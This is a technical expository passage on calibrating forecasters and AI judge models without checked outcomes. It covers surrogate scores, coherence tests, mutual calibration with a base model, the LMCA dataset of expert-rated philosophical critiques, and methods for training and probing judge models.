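If the reference votes yes on 10% of false claims and 80% of true ones, a forecast of 0.9 gets a surrogate score of −0.219 when the reference votes yes and 0.924 when it votes no. The average is 0.01 for true claims and 0.81 for false ones, which matches the forecast's Brier score in both cases. A single surrogate score means little, and it can be negative, which a real Brier score can't be. Over 1,000 true claims, the average for this forecast would have a standard error of about 0.014.

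Liu and Chen designed the surrogate score for paying people who make forecasts that nobody will check. Someone who thinks a claim has a 0.9 chance of being true expects the reference to vote yes with probability 0.73. If she were paid by a plain Brier score against that vote, she would do best to report 0.73, whereas the surrogate score makes her actual belief, 0.9, the best report.

To find the rates, Liu and Chen use agreement among randomly chosen raters. Suppose 38% of all votes are yes, two random raters both vote yes on 26.2% of claims, and three all vote yes on 20.54%. Call these shares c₁, c₂ and c₃. If the raters' errors are independent, then

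$$a+b=\frac{c_3-c_1c_2}{c_2-c_1^2}=0.9\qquad ab=\frac{c_1c_3-c_2^2}{c_2-c_1^2}=0.08$$

so the rates are 0.1 and 0.8. Either 40% of claims are true and raters mostly recognize them, or 60% are true and raters mostly get them wrong. Liu and Chen therefore need one further fact, which is whether more than half of the claims are true. These are average rates for the whole pool of raters, so nobody has to rate many claims.

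### How well surrogate scores track true scores

Liu and Chen tried the method on seven sets of human judgements with known answers. The questions were about American state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. The following table shows b − a, calculated from the error rates they report. This difference is 1 for perfect raters and 0 for raters whose votes are unrelated to the truth. The last column is the square root of the mean squared error they report between each person's surrogate and true Brier scores.

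| Questions | True b − a | Estimated b − a | Typical error of a person's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals, first set | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| State capitals, second set | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| State capitals, third set | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| General knowledge | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Skin lesions | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| Art prices, first set | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Art prices, second set | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.07 |

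Liu and Chen conclude that their estimates work reasonably well for every subject except skin lesions. That seems too generous for general knowledge, where the raters' votes were nearly unrelated to the truth but the method estimated that they were moderately informative. The estimate is never too low and usually too high. Shared errors and differences in difficulty would both have this effect, as they do in the Dawid-Skene model. An error of 0.14 is also large when answering 0.5 to every question gives a Brier score of 0.25.

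The surrogate scores were better at ranking people than at estimating their true scores. In Liu and Chen's plots, they broadly followed the order of people's true scores, while two older methods of scoring people against their peers generally did not. In a forecasting competition with over 1,000 participants and over 100 geopolitical questions, surrogate scores plotted against true scores lay close to a straight line.

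*Proxy scoring rules* take a simpler approach. They apply the Brier score to an estimate of the claim's probability, such as an extremized average of everybody's forecasts, as if it were the outcome. If q is the true probability and the proxy y′ equals q on average, a forecast p has an expected score of

$$E[(p-y')^2]=(p-q)^2+\operatorname{Var}(y')$$

If a forecaster assigns probability p to an event whose true probability is q, the expected Brier score against the outcome is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). A proxy score replaces the outcome with an estimate of q. If that estimate is unbiased, the expected proxy score is also lowest at p = q, so it can rank forecasters correctly, but its value differs from the expected Brier score. If the estimate shares the crowd's bias, the forecaster with the same bias gets the best score. The method therefore assumes that somebody already has an unbiased estimate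 of q, which is close to assuming that the problem has been solved.

In *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, Wang and colleagues used surrogate scores, proxy scores and three measures of correlation between forecasters to identify the best forecasters in 14 datasets. All five methods worked about equally well. Their top 5% of forecasters had an average Brier score of about 0.15, compared with about 0.23 for all forecasters. (Both figures are half of those in the paper, which uses a doubled Brier score.) About half of the forecasters in one method's top 30% were in the top 30% under all five, and roughly 60% of those truly belonged there.

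Averaging only the forecasters with the best surrogate scores lowered the mean Brier score over the 14 datasets from 0.145 to 0.113. The change was a statistically significant improvement on eight datasets and significantly worse on one. On one of the two sets of art prices, the selected forecasters' average scored 0.26, worse than the whole group's 0.24 and slightly worse than always answering 0.5.

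Choosing good forecasters is easier than checking their calibration. A Brier score combines calibration with sharpness, so even an accurate surrogate score does not show whether a forecaster is overconfident or uninformed. Checking calibration requires sorting the forecasts into bins and comparing them with corrected labels, as Hanada and Futami do.

Surrogate scores are easier to trust when a few outcomes are available to test them. *Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) describes a project in which people forecast whether findings in social and behavioural science would replicate. The full programme covered 3,000 publications, but planned only about 100 replications with newly collected data and about 150 with existing data. If payments depended on replications alone, participants would have reason to concentrate on the studies they expected to be chosen. The project used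 surrogate scores so that it could also pay for forecasts on studies that were not replicated. The replicated studies were a stratified random sample, which makes them a fair check on the surrogate scores.

### What coherence can detect

A model's probabilities are *coherent* if they obey the laws of probability. Some calibration errors break coherence, so they can be detected without raters or outcomes. Suppose a model's internal probability for a claim is p but it reports 0.8p + 0.1, which pulls its reports towards 0.5 in the same way that the Bayesian sampler predicts for people. As with people's ratings, comparing a claim with its negation does not reveal this error, because the two reports still add up to 1.

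For three equally likely options, exactly one of which is true, the model assigns each a probability of 0.367, so the probabilities sum to 1.1. This proves a calibration error, because a third of such options are true whatever the outcomes, while the average assigned probability is 0.367. The model's ECE on these claims is therefore at least 0.033.

For any number k of such options, equally likely or not, the reports add up to 0.8 + 0.1k. If the model distorts every probability by the same straight-line rule, the sums of 1.0 for two options and 1.1 for three are therefore enough to recover the 0.8 and the 0.1. Subtracting 0.1 from each report and dividing by 0.8 then undoes the distortion. Rescaling the reports to add up to 1 would make them coherent but would not recover the model's beliefs. For example, beliefs of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 about three options produce reports of 0.66, 0.26 and 0.18,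 which rescale to 0.60, 0.24 and 0.16.

Exaggeration can be just as hard to notice. A model that doubles its log-odds turns 0.7 into 0.84 and 0.3 into 0.16, which still add up to 1. With three equally likely options, it reports 0.2 for each, and the sum of 0.6 reveals the error. This test works only if the model judges each option separately. Software often rescales a language model's probabilities for options A, B and C to add up to 1, and then the sum is 1 however much the model exaggerates.

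Coherence tests cannot detect beliefs that are consistent but false. A model might give a probability of 0.9 to Sydney being the capital of Australia, 0.05 to Melbourne and 0.05 to Canberra. These probabilities add up to 1, and the model could answer every related question consistently and still be wrong. The same limitation applies to ACCoRD, a set of consistency tests published in 2026. If raters share a coherent but mistaken view, a model that learns it from them will pass such tests.

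### Silver standards

Psychologists use similar substitutes to assess people's judgement. In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) call coherence and agreement with the facts the gold standards of judgement. When neither is available, they suggest two *silver standards*, consistency (giving similar answers to similar cases) and discrimination (giving different answers to different cases).

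Asking raters to judge the same case twice measures their noise but not their bias. A study that Mellers and colleagues describe asked 27 general practitioners to estimate the probability of heart failure for 45 patients, five of whom appeared twice. A doctor's two estimates for the same patient differed by at most 10 percentage points in 62% of cases and by more than 20 points in 13%.

Silver standards rest on the assumption that people who do well on them also tend to be right. To test this, Mellers and colleagues compared *superforecasters*, the most accurate 2% of participants in large geopolitical forecasting tournaments, with less accurate forecasters and with undergraduates. In two surveys, respondents assigned numbers to phrases such as "likely" and "almost impossible" in statements about different events. Respondents counted as consistent if the event made little difference to the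 number they gave a phrase, and as good at discrimination if their numbers for "almost certain" and "almost impossible" were far apart. Other tasks tested coherence, mostly with Bayesian reasoning problems.

The superforecasters matched or beat the other groups on all these standards. This gives the assumption some support, but the groups also differed in other ways. The superforecasters had worked in teams, while the regular forecasters had worked alone and received no training in probability. The undergraduates were about 17 years younger than the forecasters. The comparison therefore does not show that silver standards can identify the better of two similar raters.

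Earlier research on individuals mostly found only weak links between coherence and accuracy. Mellers and colleagues also cite studies in which giving more weight to coherent people made the group's forecast over 30% more accurate than a simple average. So coherence may be useful for weighting raters even though it is a poor guide to whether a given rater is right.

The silver standards of consistency and discrimination are nearly useless for testing the calibration of models trained on ratings. Such a model usually gives the same answer whenever it sees the same input, so it is more consistent than any of its raters. If it has learned to give fluent claims a probability of 0.9 and clumsy ones 0.1, it also discriminates well. Averaging out noise in the ratings improves a model on both standards without reducing its bias.

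### Borrowing calibration from a second model

A second model can provide the missing information if it is better calibrated than the first. In *Calibration without Ground Truth*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider a strong but miscalibrated *primary* model and a weaker *reference* model that is calibrated to outcomes. In their example, both models estimate the chance that an investment will double in value. The primary model predicts 0.1 half of the time and 0.7 the other half, for an average of 0.4, while the reference model always predicts 0.5.

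If one model gives each investment in a set a 40% chance of doubling and another gives each a 50% chance, they cannot both be calibrated, because the same investments cannot double both 40% and 50% of the time. Two models are *mutually calibrated* if some assignment of outcomes would make both of them calibrated. Checking this requires only their predictions on the same unlabelled questions.

Kong and colleagues compare a failure of mutual calibration to an opportunity for riskless profit. Suppose each model's predicted probability sets the price at which a trader can buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if an investment doubles. A trader could buy tickets at the primary model's prices, which average 0.4, and sell them at the reference model's price of 0.5. She would gain an average of 0.1 per ticket, whatever happened to the investments.

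If the reference is calibrated, the primary model's predictions must change. If x is the share of investments that double when the primary model predicts 0.1, and y is the share when it predicts 0.7, a calibrated reference implies that x and y average 0.5 but does not determine either one. Kong and colleagues pick the pair with this average that is closest to the primary model's predictions, a step called *projection*. For the Brier score, closeness means squared distance, so the predictions 0.1 and 0.7 become 0.2 and 0.8.

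This improves the Brier score by 0.01 for every possible x and y. If the true shares are 0.2 and 0.8, the corrected model is perfectly calibrated. If they are both 0.5, the primary model's distinctions are worthless and the corrected model's ECE remains 0.3. The guarantee applies only to the score that the projection uses, not to ECE.

The general theorem has the same form. For any assignment of outcomes under which the reference is calibrated, the projected model improves on the primary one by at least the distance between them. This is because the pairs of shares compatible with the reference form a convex set that contains the true pair. Moving from a point outside a convex set to the nearest point in it reduces the distance to every point in the set. If the two models are mutually calibrated, the primary model is already in the set, and no correction can guarantee an improvement.

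The reference in the example only fixed an average, so it could not have detected a model that was overconfident in both directions. A reference that distinguishes between claims can help detect this. Suppose a calibrated reference assigns 0.6 to half of the claims and 0.4 to the rest, while the primary model assigns 0.9 to half and 0.1 to the rest. Their predictions are on the same side of 0.5 for 80% of claims. Because the reference is calibrated, at most 80% of the claims the primary model rates 0.9 can be true, and at least 20% of those it rates 0.1 must be true. The projection therefore changes 0.9 to 0.8 and 0.1 to 0.2. The true shares might be much closer to 0.5, but the two models' predictions contain no further evidence of that.

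### Results with language models

Kong and colleagues tested the method on three families of language models with about eight billion parameters each. In each family, the primary model had been further trained to follow instructions, and the reference was the base model before that training. Base models are often less accurate but better calibrated. The researchers used each model's answers to multiple-choice questions and its confidence in those answers. They learned the correction on one set of questions, then tested it on another set without using the reference model.

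The table shows the ECE of the models' confidence in their answers. The agreement method is an earlier technique that also needs no outcomes. It fits a temperature to make the primary model's confidence resemble the reference's on questions where both give the same answer. The last column shows ordinary temperature scaling, which uses outcomes.

| Test and model | Reference | Primary | After projection | Agreement method | Temperature fitted to outcomes |
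|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux, Qwen3 | 0.031 | 0.127 | 0.035 | 0.099 | 0.043 |
| MMLU-Redux, LLaMA-3.1 | 0.021 | 0.253 | 0.134 | 0.045 | 0.036 |
| MMLU-Redux, Ministral-3 | 0.053 | 0.166 | 0.022 | 0.091 | 0.045 |
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen3 | 0.061 | 0.136 | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.027 |
| CommonsenseQA, LLaMA-3.1 | 0.036 | 0.210 | 0.105 | 0.074 | 0.047 |
| CommonsenseQA, Ministral-3 | 0.135 | 0.169 | 0.057 | 0.167 | 0.111 |

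Projection reduced the primary model's ECE by more than 40% in every row and left its accuracy almost unchanged. The agreement method has no comparable guarantee, but it did much better than projection with LLaMA. Kong and colleagues attribute projection's weaker result there to a base model that was unusually often unsure of its answer, which left projection with little information. Projection corrects the primary model only enough to remove its contradiction with the base model, and there is less contradiction to remove when the base model is unsure.

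The correction is not always the best use of a reference. On CommonsenseQA, the base version of Qwen3 was slightly more accurate than the primary model (83.2% against 82.8%) and had a better Brier score than the corrected model. Using the base model directly would have been better here, but identifying it as the better choice requires outcomes.

### How to know that the reference is calibrated

The guarantee depends on the reference being calibrated, and a bad reference can make predictions worse. In the investment example, the projection adds 0.1 to each prediction to match the reference's average of 0.5. If only 40% of investments double, the primary model may have been perfectly calibrated, and the correction worsens its Brier score by 0.01. In this example, the correction helps only if more than 45% of investments double, which is when the reference's average is closer to the true rate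 than the primary model's.

Kong and colleagues prove a more general result, in which the guaranteed gain shrinks as the reference's calibration error grows and disappears once that error is large enough. An imperfect reference can still help. In the last row of the table, the base model's ECE was 0.135, only slightly better than the primary model's, but the corrected model's was 0.057. The theorem does not guarantee this improvement, because it concerns the worst case for a different score.

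Some references are calibrated by construction. If software shuffles the four options of each question, every position is correct a quarter of the time, so a predictor that gives each position 0.25 is calibrated. Its calibration is certain only because it carries no information about the individual questions. Kong and colleagues found that a uniform reference like this reduced ECE much less than the base models did.

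For a more informative reference, they recommend relying on prior knowledge about the type of model or checking a small set of questions with known answers. The second option requires collecting outcomes, but only to choose the reference, not to fit the correction. Someone with enough outcomes to verify a reference might also use them to fit a temperature, which is a single number. Fitting a temperature did better than projection in three of the six rows. One could instead check the reference with corrected labels, but then the whole procedure depends on the raters' errors again.

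Prior knowledge is a weaker reason to use a base model as the reference when nobody can check the claims. Kong and colleagues' evidence that base models are well calibrated comes from test questions with agreed answers, where most of what people write is probably right. Where most people are wrong, a base model would be calibrated to what people write rather than to outcomes. Using it as the reference would then pull a better model towards the popular mistake, and comparing the two models' predictions would not reveal the error.

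## Models trained on human ratings as judges

A *judge model* scores texts, claims or arguments in place of a human rater. Some of these scores can never be checked against an outcome. For example, nobody can look up whether an objection to a moral theory is a good one, so developers have no checked cases for calibrating the judge and must train and test it on ratings alone.

### Rating critiques instead of conclusions

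*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) calls a question *conceptual* if it has no realistically accessible answer and no accepted method for finding one, but people can still make progress on it by debating arguments. The dataset, now called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), contains short texts that take a position on philosophy, decision theory, AI safety or politics. Each text comes with one or more expert-rated critiques.

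The premise is that people who disagree about utilitarianism can often agree on whether a particular objection to it is any good. For example, the objection that utilitarianism cannot handle infinite amounts of happiness is sensible against a general defence of the theory, but nearly irrelevant to a defence that explicitly covers only finite cases.

One argument in the dataset is meant to derive an "ought" from an "is". Its premises are that "Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline" is one of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. Its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts rated this critique 0, 0 and 0.05 overall, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Another critique is that the hidden "ought" is in the second premise, which implies that people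 ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. It received 0.95, 1 and 1. The language model Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9, one of its largest errors on the dataset.

Experts give each critique seven ratings from 0 to 1.

| Rating | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
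| Correctness | How much of the critique is true |
| Clarity | How well a careful reader can pin down its meaning |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing to the argument |
| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one point |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

The product of centrality and strength is roughly the fraction by which a reader who had found the position compelling should lower her confidence in it, so a product of 0.25 means lowering it by a quarter. Suppose a text argues that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that either would establish Z. Refuting X lowers the probability of Z from 75% to 50%, a drop of one third, so an attack on X has a centrality of about 1/3. If the attack only half succeeds, its strength is 0.5 and the product is about 0.17. Raters often can't tell whether a critique makes a weak attack on a central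 claim or a strong attack on a minor one, so Cooper and colleagues compare only the products.

The overall rating starts from this product, which the rater adjusts for insight, clarity and errors. It measures quality and is not a probability. A rating of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of such critiques are right, and no other event has a frequency that the rating could match, so calibration to outcomes is undefined. At best, a judge can match the average rating that experts would give.

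### Who rated the critiques

The LMCA dataset has grown since 2025 and now has 560 texts, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*). Emery Cooper, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, rated all but 16 of the critiques, and more than half of them have no second rating, so a judge trained on LMCA mostly learns what one expert thinks.

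Each rating of a short text and critique takes about 5 to 15 minutes, far longer than most ratings discussed so far. Raters do not see who wrote a critique, though they can often guess when it was a language model. When two experts differ widely, they discuss the critique, and either may add a new rating if the other has noticed something she overlooked. Cooper also rechecked the ratings on which she differed most from the best model judges. This probably corrected some slips, but the labels are therefore not completely independent of the models, and the check would have missed any error she shared with them.

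To measure agreement, Cooper and colleagues had four experts rate the same 52 critiques and two more rate some of them. The experts first rated alone, then spent seven to eight hours in meetings and changed their ratings where the arguments persuaded them. They were told not to change a rating merely because others disagreed. Most large disagreements came from different readings of a text or from different views about how much detail a refutation needs, and discussion reduced nearly all of them to within 0.3.

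Three large disagreements remained. One concerned a text proposing that the state mix ethnic groups in every residential district, relocating households if necessary. The critique was that people have a right to choose where they live. The experts' overall ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.70, largely because they disagreed about whether anyone proposing this would already have taken the objection into account.

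Such discussions reduce noise but cannot show whether the experts share a bias. The four who rated everything are all authors of the dataset, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have rated differently. Even so, the agreement gives their premise some support, because raters with opposite views about a critique's conclusion still largely agreed on its strength.

### Two ways of scoring a judge

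The first scoring function, the *weighted pairwise ranking error*, compares critiques of the same text. For each pair, the judge gets no penalty if it puts them in the same order as the expert. If it reverses the order, the penalty is the difference between the expert's two ratings, and if it rates them equally, the penalty is half of that. Writing r for the expert's overall ratings, the error for one text is

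$$\frac{1}{\text{number of pairs}}\sum_{i<j} |r_i-r_j|\times\begin{cases}0 & \text{same order}\\ \tfrac12 & \text{judge ties}\\ 1 & \text{opposite order}\end{cases}$$

and the final score averages this over all texts. Suppose an expert rates three critiques 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, and a judge gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5. The judge gets only the last two in the wrong order, so the error is 0.3 divided by 3, or 0.1. In the 2025 tests, random ratings had an error of 0.173 and the best model, GPT-5, had 0.080.

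Halving all of a judge's ratings would leave this error unchanged, so it cannot measure calibration to raters. The second function, the *custom weighted loss*, does depend on the scale. It adds up the absolute differences between the judge's and the expert's ratings, written Δ here:

$$0.5\,\Delta_{\text{overall}}+0.2\,\Delta_{\text{centrality}\times\text{strength}}+0.1\,\Delta_{\text{correctness}}+0.1\,\Delta_{\text{clarity}}+0.05\,\Delta_{\text{dead weight}}+0.05\,\Delta_{\text{single issue}}$$

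If the expert's clarity rating is below 0.5, the loss uses only the overall and clarity ratings, weighted equally, because the other ratings mean little when nobody can understand the critique.

Absolute differences have the flaw described in the first section. When a judge can't tell certain critiques apart, it minimizes its expected loss by giving them all the expert's median rating, so a low custom loss doesn't show that the judge is calibrated to the expert's average rating.

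Squared error would reward judges for predicting the average rating, but Cooper and colleagues hesitate to use it because it penalizes judges for the general level of their ratings as well as for misjudging arguments. This objection is reasonable if one only wants to rank critiques. But in 2025, only a few frontier models had a lower squared error on the overall rating than a constant guess of the dataset's average, a little over 0.3, so most of the models needed recalibration before a rating of 0.9 could be taken at face value.

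### Why the best attainable score is about 85

The public leaderboard uses a third measure, the LMCA score. This is the correlation between a judge's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. To score 100, a judge would have to reproduce those averages exactly, up to a change of scale. Cooper and colleagues estimate from the agreement between experts that even ideal ratings would score only about 85.

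A simple model explains the gap. Let t be the ideal rating of a critique and e the noise in the recorded rating. If the noise is unrelated to t, a judge that always gives the ideal rating has a correlation with the recorded ratings of

$$\operatorname{corr}(t,\,t+e)=\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(t)}{\operatorname{Var}(t)+\operatorname{Var}(e)}}$$

A correlation of 0.85 means that about 72% of the variance in the recorded ratings comes from the critiques and 28% from noise. The correlation between two equally noisy experts would be 0.72, because both experts' ratings contain noise. A judge could therefore predict one expert's ratings better than another expert does, with a correlation anywhere from 0.72 to 0.85, just by averaging out noise.

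A judge trained on LMCA could score above 85, because some of the difference between experts comes from their stable leanings, which the judge can learn. If half of the apparent noise came from Cooper's predictable leanings, a judge that learned them could score about 93 without evaluating arguments any better. A score above 85 would therefore be a reason to suspect that the judge had learned her personal views. This was still hypothetical in August 2026, when the best general models scored well below 85.

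### Fine-tuning a judge on the ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, published in August 2026, reports the first results from training a model on LMCA. The usual way to get ratings from a model is to have it reason in writing several times and average its answers. This takes a lot of compute, and training a model to reason well would require examples of good reasoning, which take experts much longer to write than ratings.

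The researchers instead asked for a single digit from 0 to 9, with no written reasoning. The rating is the average of the digits, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. Before training, skipping the reasoning raised the ranking error of the open model Qwen 3.6-27B only slightly, from 0.100 to 0.108. Claude Opus 4.8's error rose more in relative terms, from 0.050 to 0.065.

They then fine-tuned Qwen with cross-entropy against a bell curve over digits centred on the expert's rating, similar to the soft labels Wang and colleagues used for probability bins. They trained only a small set of added weights (LoRA). They split the data into training and test sets in five different ways and trained for three passes through the training set. The ranking error on the test critiques fell in all five splits. Training closed about half of the gap between Qwen and Opus 4.8, and the trained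 judge often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Three epochs were too few. On the fourth split, the researchers also trained for twelve epochs, using 262 critiques instead of 343 because they set some aside for validation.

| Test critiques, split 4 | Before training | 3 epochs | 12 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.1106 | 0.0758 | 0.0532 |
| Mandarin translation | 0.0980 | 0.0835 | 0.0547 |

The longer training cut the ranking error in English by about half. That is a large gain from a few hundred ratings, though it comes from a single split. The model's fit to its training ratings rose from 0.20 after three epochs to 0.98 after twelve. If more than a quarter of the variance in those ratings is noise, a fit of 0.98 means the model had memorized much of the noise. It still ranked new critiques better, but memorizing the noise may have made its ratings too extreme, which ranking error does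 not measure.

### Poor critiques written by models

Most of the improvement came from poor critiques, especially those written by language models. The next table covers the test critiques in one split that the expert rated 0.1 or lower.

| Author of the poor critique | Number | Average rating before training | Rated 0.9 or higher before training | Rated 0.9 or higher after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
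| Language model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Human | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

Before training, Qwen gave 17 of the 58 model-written critiques nearly the top rating. After training it gave none of them such a rating, which is encouraging, but this would also happen if it never rated anything 0.9 or higher. That may be the case, because the model had fitted its training ratings only loosely after three epochs, so its ratings may have stayed close to the average. The share of good critiques it still rated highly would help to settle this. The lower ranking error is better evidence of improvement, since moving every rating towards the average would not reduce it.

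The researchers suggest that Qwen may have overrated these critiques because their style was fluent and confident. They say the way Cooper and colleagues built the dataset may also have contributed. Cooper and colleagues generated many of the critiques with language models and kept some that the best model judges disagreed about or rated highly, so a model is more likely to overrate the poor critiques in this dataset than most other poor critiques.

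Under the first explanation, a judge could easily improve without understanding any arguments. In LMCA, model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, while the long ones the experts wrote themselves are almost always strong, so a judge could learn to recognize who wrote a critique and rate it accordingly. Cooper and colleagues warned about this in 2025.

The researchers tested whether the trained judge had just memorized the wording of its training examples by having it rate rewritten versions of the critiques. It had not, since it kept its advantage over the untrained model. It also gave a rewritten critique almost the same rating as the original, but this is little evidence about the effect of training, because the untrained model's ratings were nearly as stable, including its overly generous ones.

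Mandarin translations are a harder test because they change nearly every surface feature of the text. After three epochs, the trained judge did worse than the untrained one on translations in two of the five splits. On the fourth split, training for twelve epochs brought the errors in the two languages close together, which suggests that short training was part of the problem. The researchers acknowledge that the judge could still be relying on cues that survive both rewriting and translation, such as a critique's length or an objection that models tend to raise.

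A stricter test would use critiques from a single source, so that a judge could not score well by recognizing who wrote them. Experts could also write pairs of critiques that differ in one decisive step, like the two replies to the argument about Aunt Dahlia.

### Whether the judge is better than its expert

As with Evans and colleagues' models, none of these tests could show the judge doing better than the expert whose ratings it learned, because those ratings were also the standard. A fairer test would train a judge on Cooper's ratings of other critiques, then use the 52 critiques with several ratings to compare how far the judge's ratings and her first ratings each are from the other experts' average rating. If the judge came closer, it would have averaged out some of her noise. This would not prove that the judge was right, because the other experts might share her biases.

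Cooper and colleagues ran a similar comparison for general models in 2025. They measured ranking errors against the experts' average rating after discussion. Individual experts' first ratings had errors between 0.007 and 0.024, while GPT-5's error was 0.068. The comparison favoured the experts, because each one's revised ratings were part of that average. It was also imprecise, because GPT-5's margin of error was about as large as its score.

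### Predicting how people would vote

A judge can also report a probability that corresponds to something countable, such as the share of people who would prefer one of two answers. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained judges to do this in *Judging with Confidence*. The judge reads a question and two responses, A and B, and states the probability that a randomly chosen person would prefer B. The training aims to calibrate this probability to raters' preferences.

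The researchers had two kinds of training data of equal cost. One was 5,000 comparisons with ten votes each, and they fine-tuned models to write out the share of votes for B. The other was 50,000 comparisons with one vote each. There they used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The reward for stating p was

$$1-(p-y)^2$$

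where y is 1 if the vote was for B and 0 if it was for A. This reward is one minus the Brier score, which is a proper scoring rule, so one vote per comparison is enough in principle.

However, the votes came from a single language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rather than from people. The researchers prompted it to vote as a randomly chosen persona. The spread of votes therefore reflects how Gemini simulates different people, and a judge that predicts this spread perfectly is calibrated to Gemini.

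The table shows results on 1,000 new comparisons with ten Gemini votes each. Distance is the mean squared difference between the judge's probability and the share of votes for B. The first two rows are baselines in which the probability comes from the untrained model's preference for the answer "A" or "B".

| Method | Gemma-2-9B, distance | Gemma-2-9B, ECE | Qwen-2.5-7B, distance | Qwen-2.5-7B, ECE |
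|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probabilities | 0.116 | 0.129 | 0.178 | 0.210 |
| With temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.083 | 0.117 | 0.153 |
| Fine-tuned on vote shares | 0.097 | 0.097 | 0.114 | 0.134 |
| Reinforcement learning on single votes | 0.076 | 0.088 | 0.089 | 0.102 |

Reinforcement learning gave the smallest distance for both models. Li and colleagues state that their methods beat the baselines on every measure, but for Gemma, temperature scaling had a slightly lower ECE than either method. Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, thus achieved much of the improvement.

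The distance is the more trustworthy measure here. The paper's Brier scores exceed the distances by an amount that varies by method. If the scores were computed against individual votes, the excess would be roughly constant, so they were probably computed with the majority vote as the correct answer. If the ECE was too, it penalizes an exact prediction of the vote shares, as Baan and colleagues showed.

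Li and colleagues conclude that collecting one vote on each of many comparisons is more efficient than collecting ten votes on each of a few. This agrees with Cheng and colleagues' theory, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect because it also used a different training method for each dataset. Fine-tuning on written numbers can lead a model to state the most likely number, while the Brier reward favours the mean. This difference in training could explain part of the gap in results even if both methods had used the same votes.

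A judge can also show *positional bias*, a tendency to favour whichever response comes first or second. If it gives response B a probability of 0.7, it should still give B 0.7 when the order is swapped. The untrained Qwen model reached the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time, and reinforcement learning raised this to 90%. Training included every comparison in both orders, so it taught this consistency directly.

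Only one test used human votes. Three people voted on each of its 1,000 comparisons, which came from the PandaLM dataset. The Gemma judge trained by reinforcement learning agreed with the majority 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. Their F1 scores, which also penalize neglecting the less common verdicts, were almost equal, at 0.622 and 0.618. The test did not measure calibration, so it is unknown how well these judges' probabilities match real people's votes.

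### Reading confidence from a judge's activations

In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that a judge has picked the right response, which helps when a user mainly wants to know whether to trust a verdict. They leave the judge unchanged and fit a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the numbers in one of the judge's middle layers at the last token. They choose the weights to minimize the Brier score against a label that is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong.

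The meaning of "right" depends on the data. In about 12,700 of the training comparisons, one response was correct according to a benchmark in a subject such as mathematics or coding, so the target is calibration to outcomes. In another 10,200, the right response was the one a person preferred, so the target is calibration to raters. The table shows the ECE for two of the eight judges. The baselines are the judge's verbalized confidence and the share of ten sampled verdicts that agree with the majority. The last two tests in each group use benchmarks the probe was not trained on.

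| Judge and test | Stated confidence | Agreement of ten samples | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, correct answers | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 |
| Llama 70B, human preferences | 0.121 | 0.223 | 0.047 |
| Llama 70B, JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| Llama 70B, RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |
| Qwen 32B, correct answers | 0.108 | 0.137 | 0.028 |
| Qwen 32B, human preferences | 0.194 | 0.065 | 0.077 |
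| Qwen 32B, JudgeBench | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| Qwen 32B, RewardBench | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

The probe was usually the best calibrated, and it needs only one verdict where sampling needs ten. It did worse on RewardBench, where the judges were more often right. Radharapu and colleagues describe the probe as conservative and argue that this is desirable in medicine or law, but underconfidence is also a calibration error. A probe likely learns how often its judge is right on the training questions, so its probabilities are too low when new questions are easier and would presumably be too high when they are harder.

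The probe was also not much better than stated confidence at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, despite its better calibration. On JudgeBench, the probe for Llama 70B gave a right verdict a higher probability than a wrong one 58.1% of the time, compared with 57.9% for stated confidence, although its ECE was about half as large. For a smaller Llama model, the probe did so only 52.4% of the time, which is close to guessing. Much of the improvement in ECE therefore came from lowering confidence overall, which a forecaster can do by always giving the base rate.

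Training a probe requires labelled verdicts, and Radharapu and colleagues note that the method does not work where no true verdicts exist. For critiques of philosophical arguments, one could train a probe only to predict whether an expert would agree with the judge.

### Correcting a judge with a few human ratings

Probes also need access to a model's internals, which commercial models do not offer. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, need only the judge's ratings and a small set of human ones. Their target is the distribution of human ratings. The method, called Bridge, assumes that people rate a response according to a hidden score Z_h and that the judge responds to the same score in a distorted form:

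$$Z_{\text{judge}}=\beta\,Z_h+\gamma^{\top}X$$

Here X contains features that might affect the judge differently from people, such as a response's length or tone, and γ is the size of each effect. The slope β is above 1 if the judge exaggerates, as in the earlier model of raters who give probabilities, but in this model the human ratings set the overall scale.

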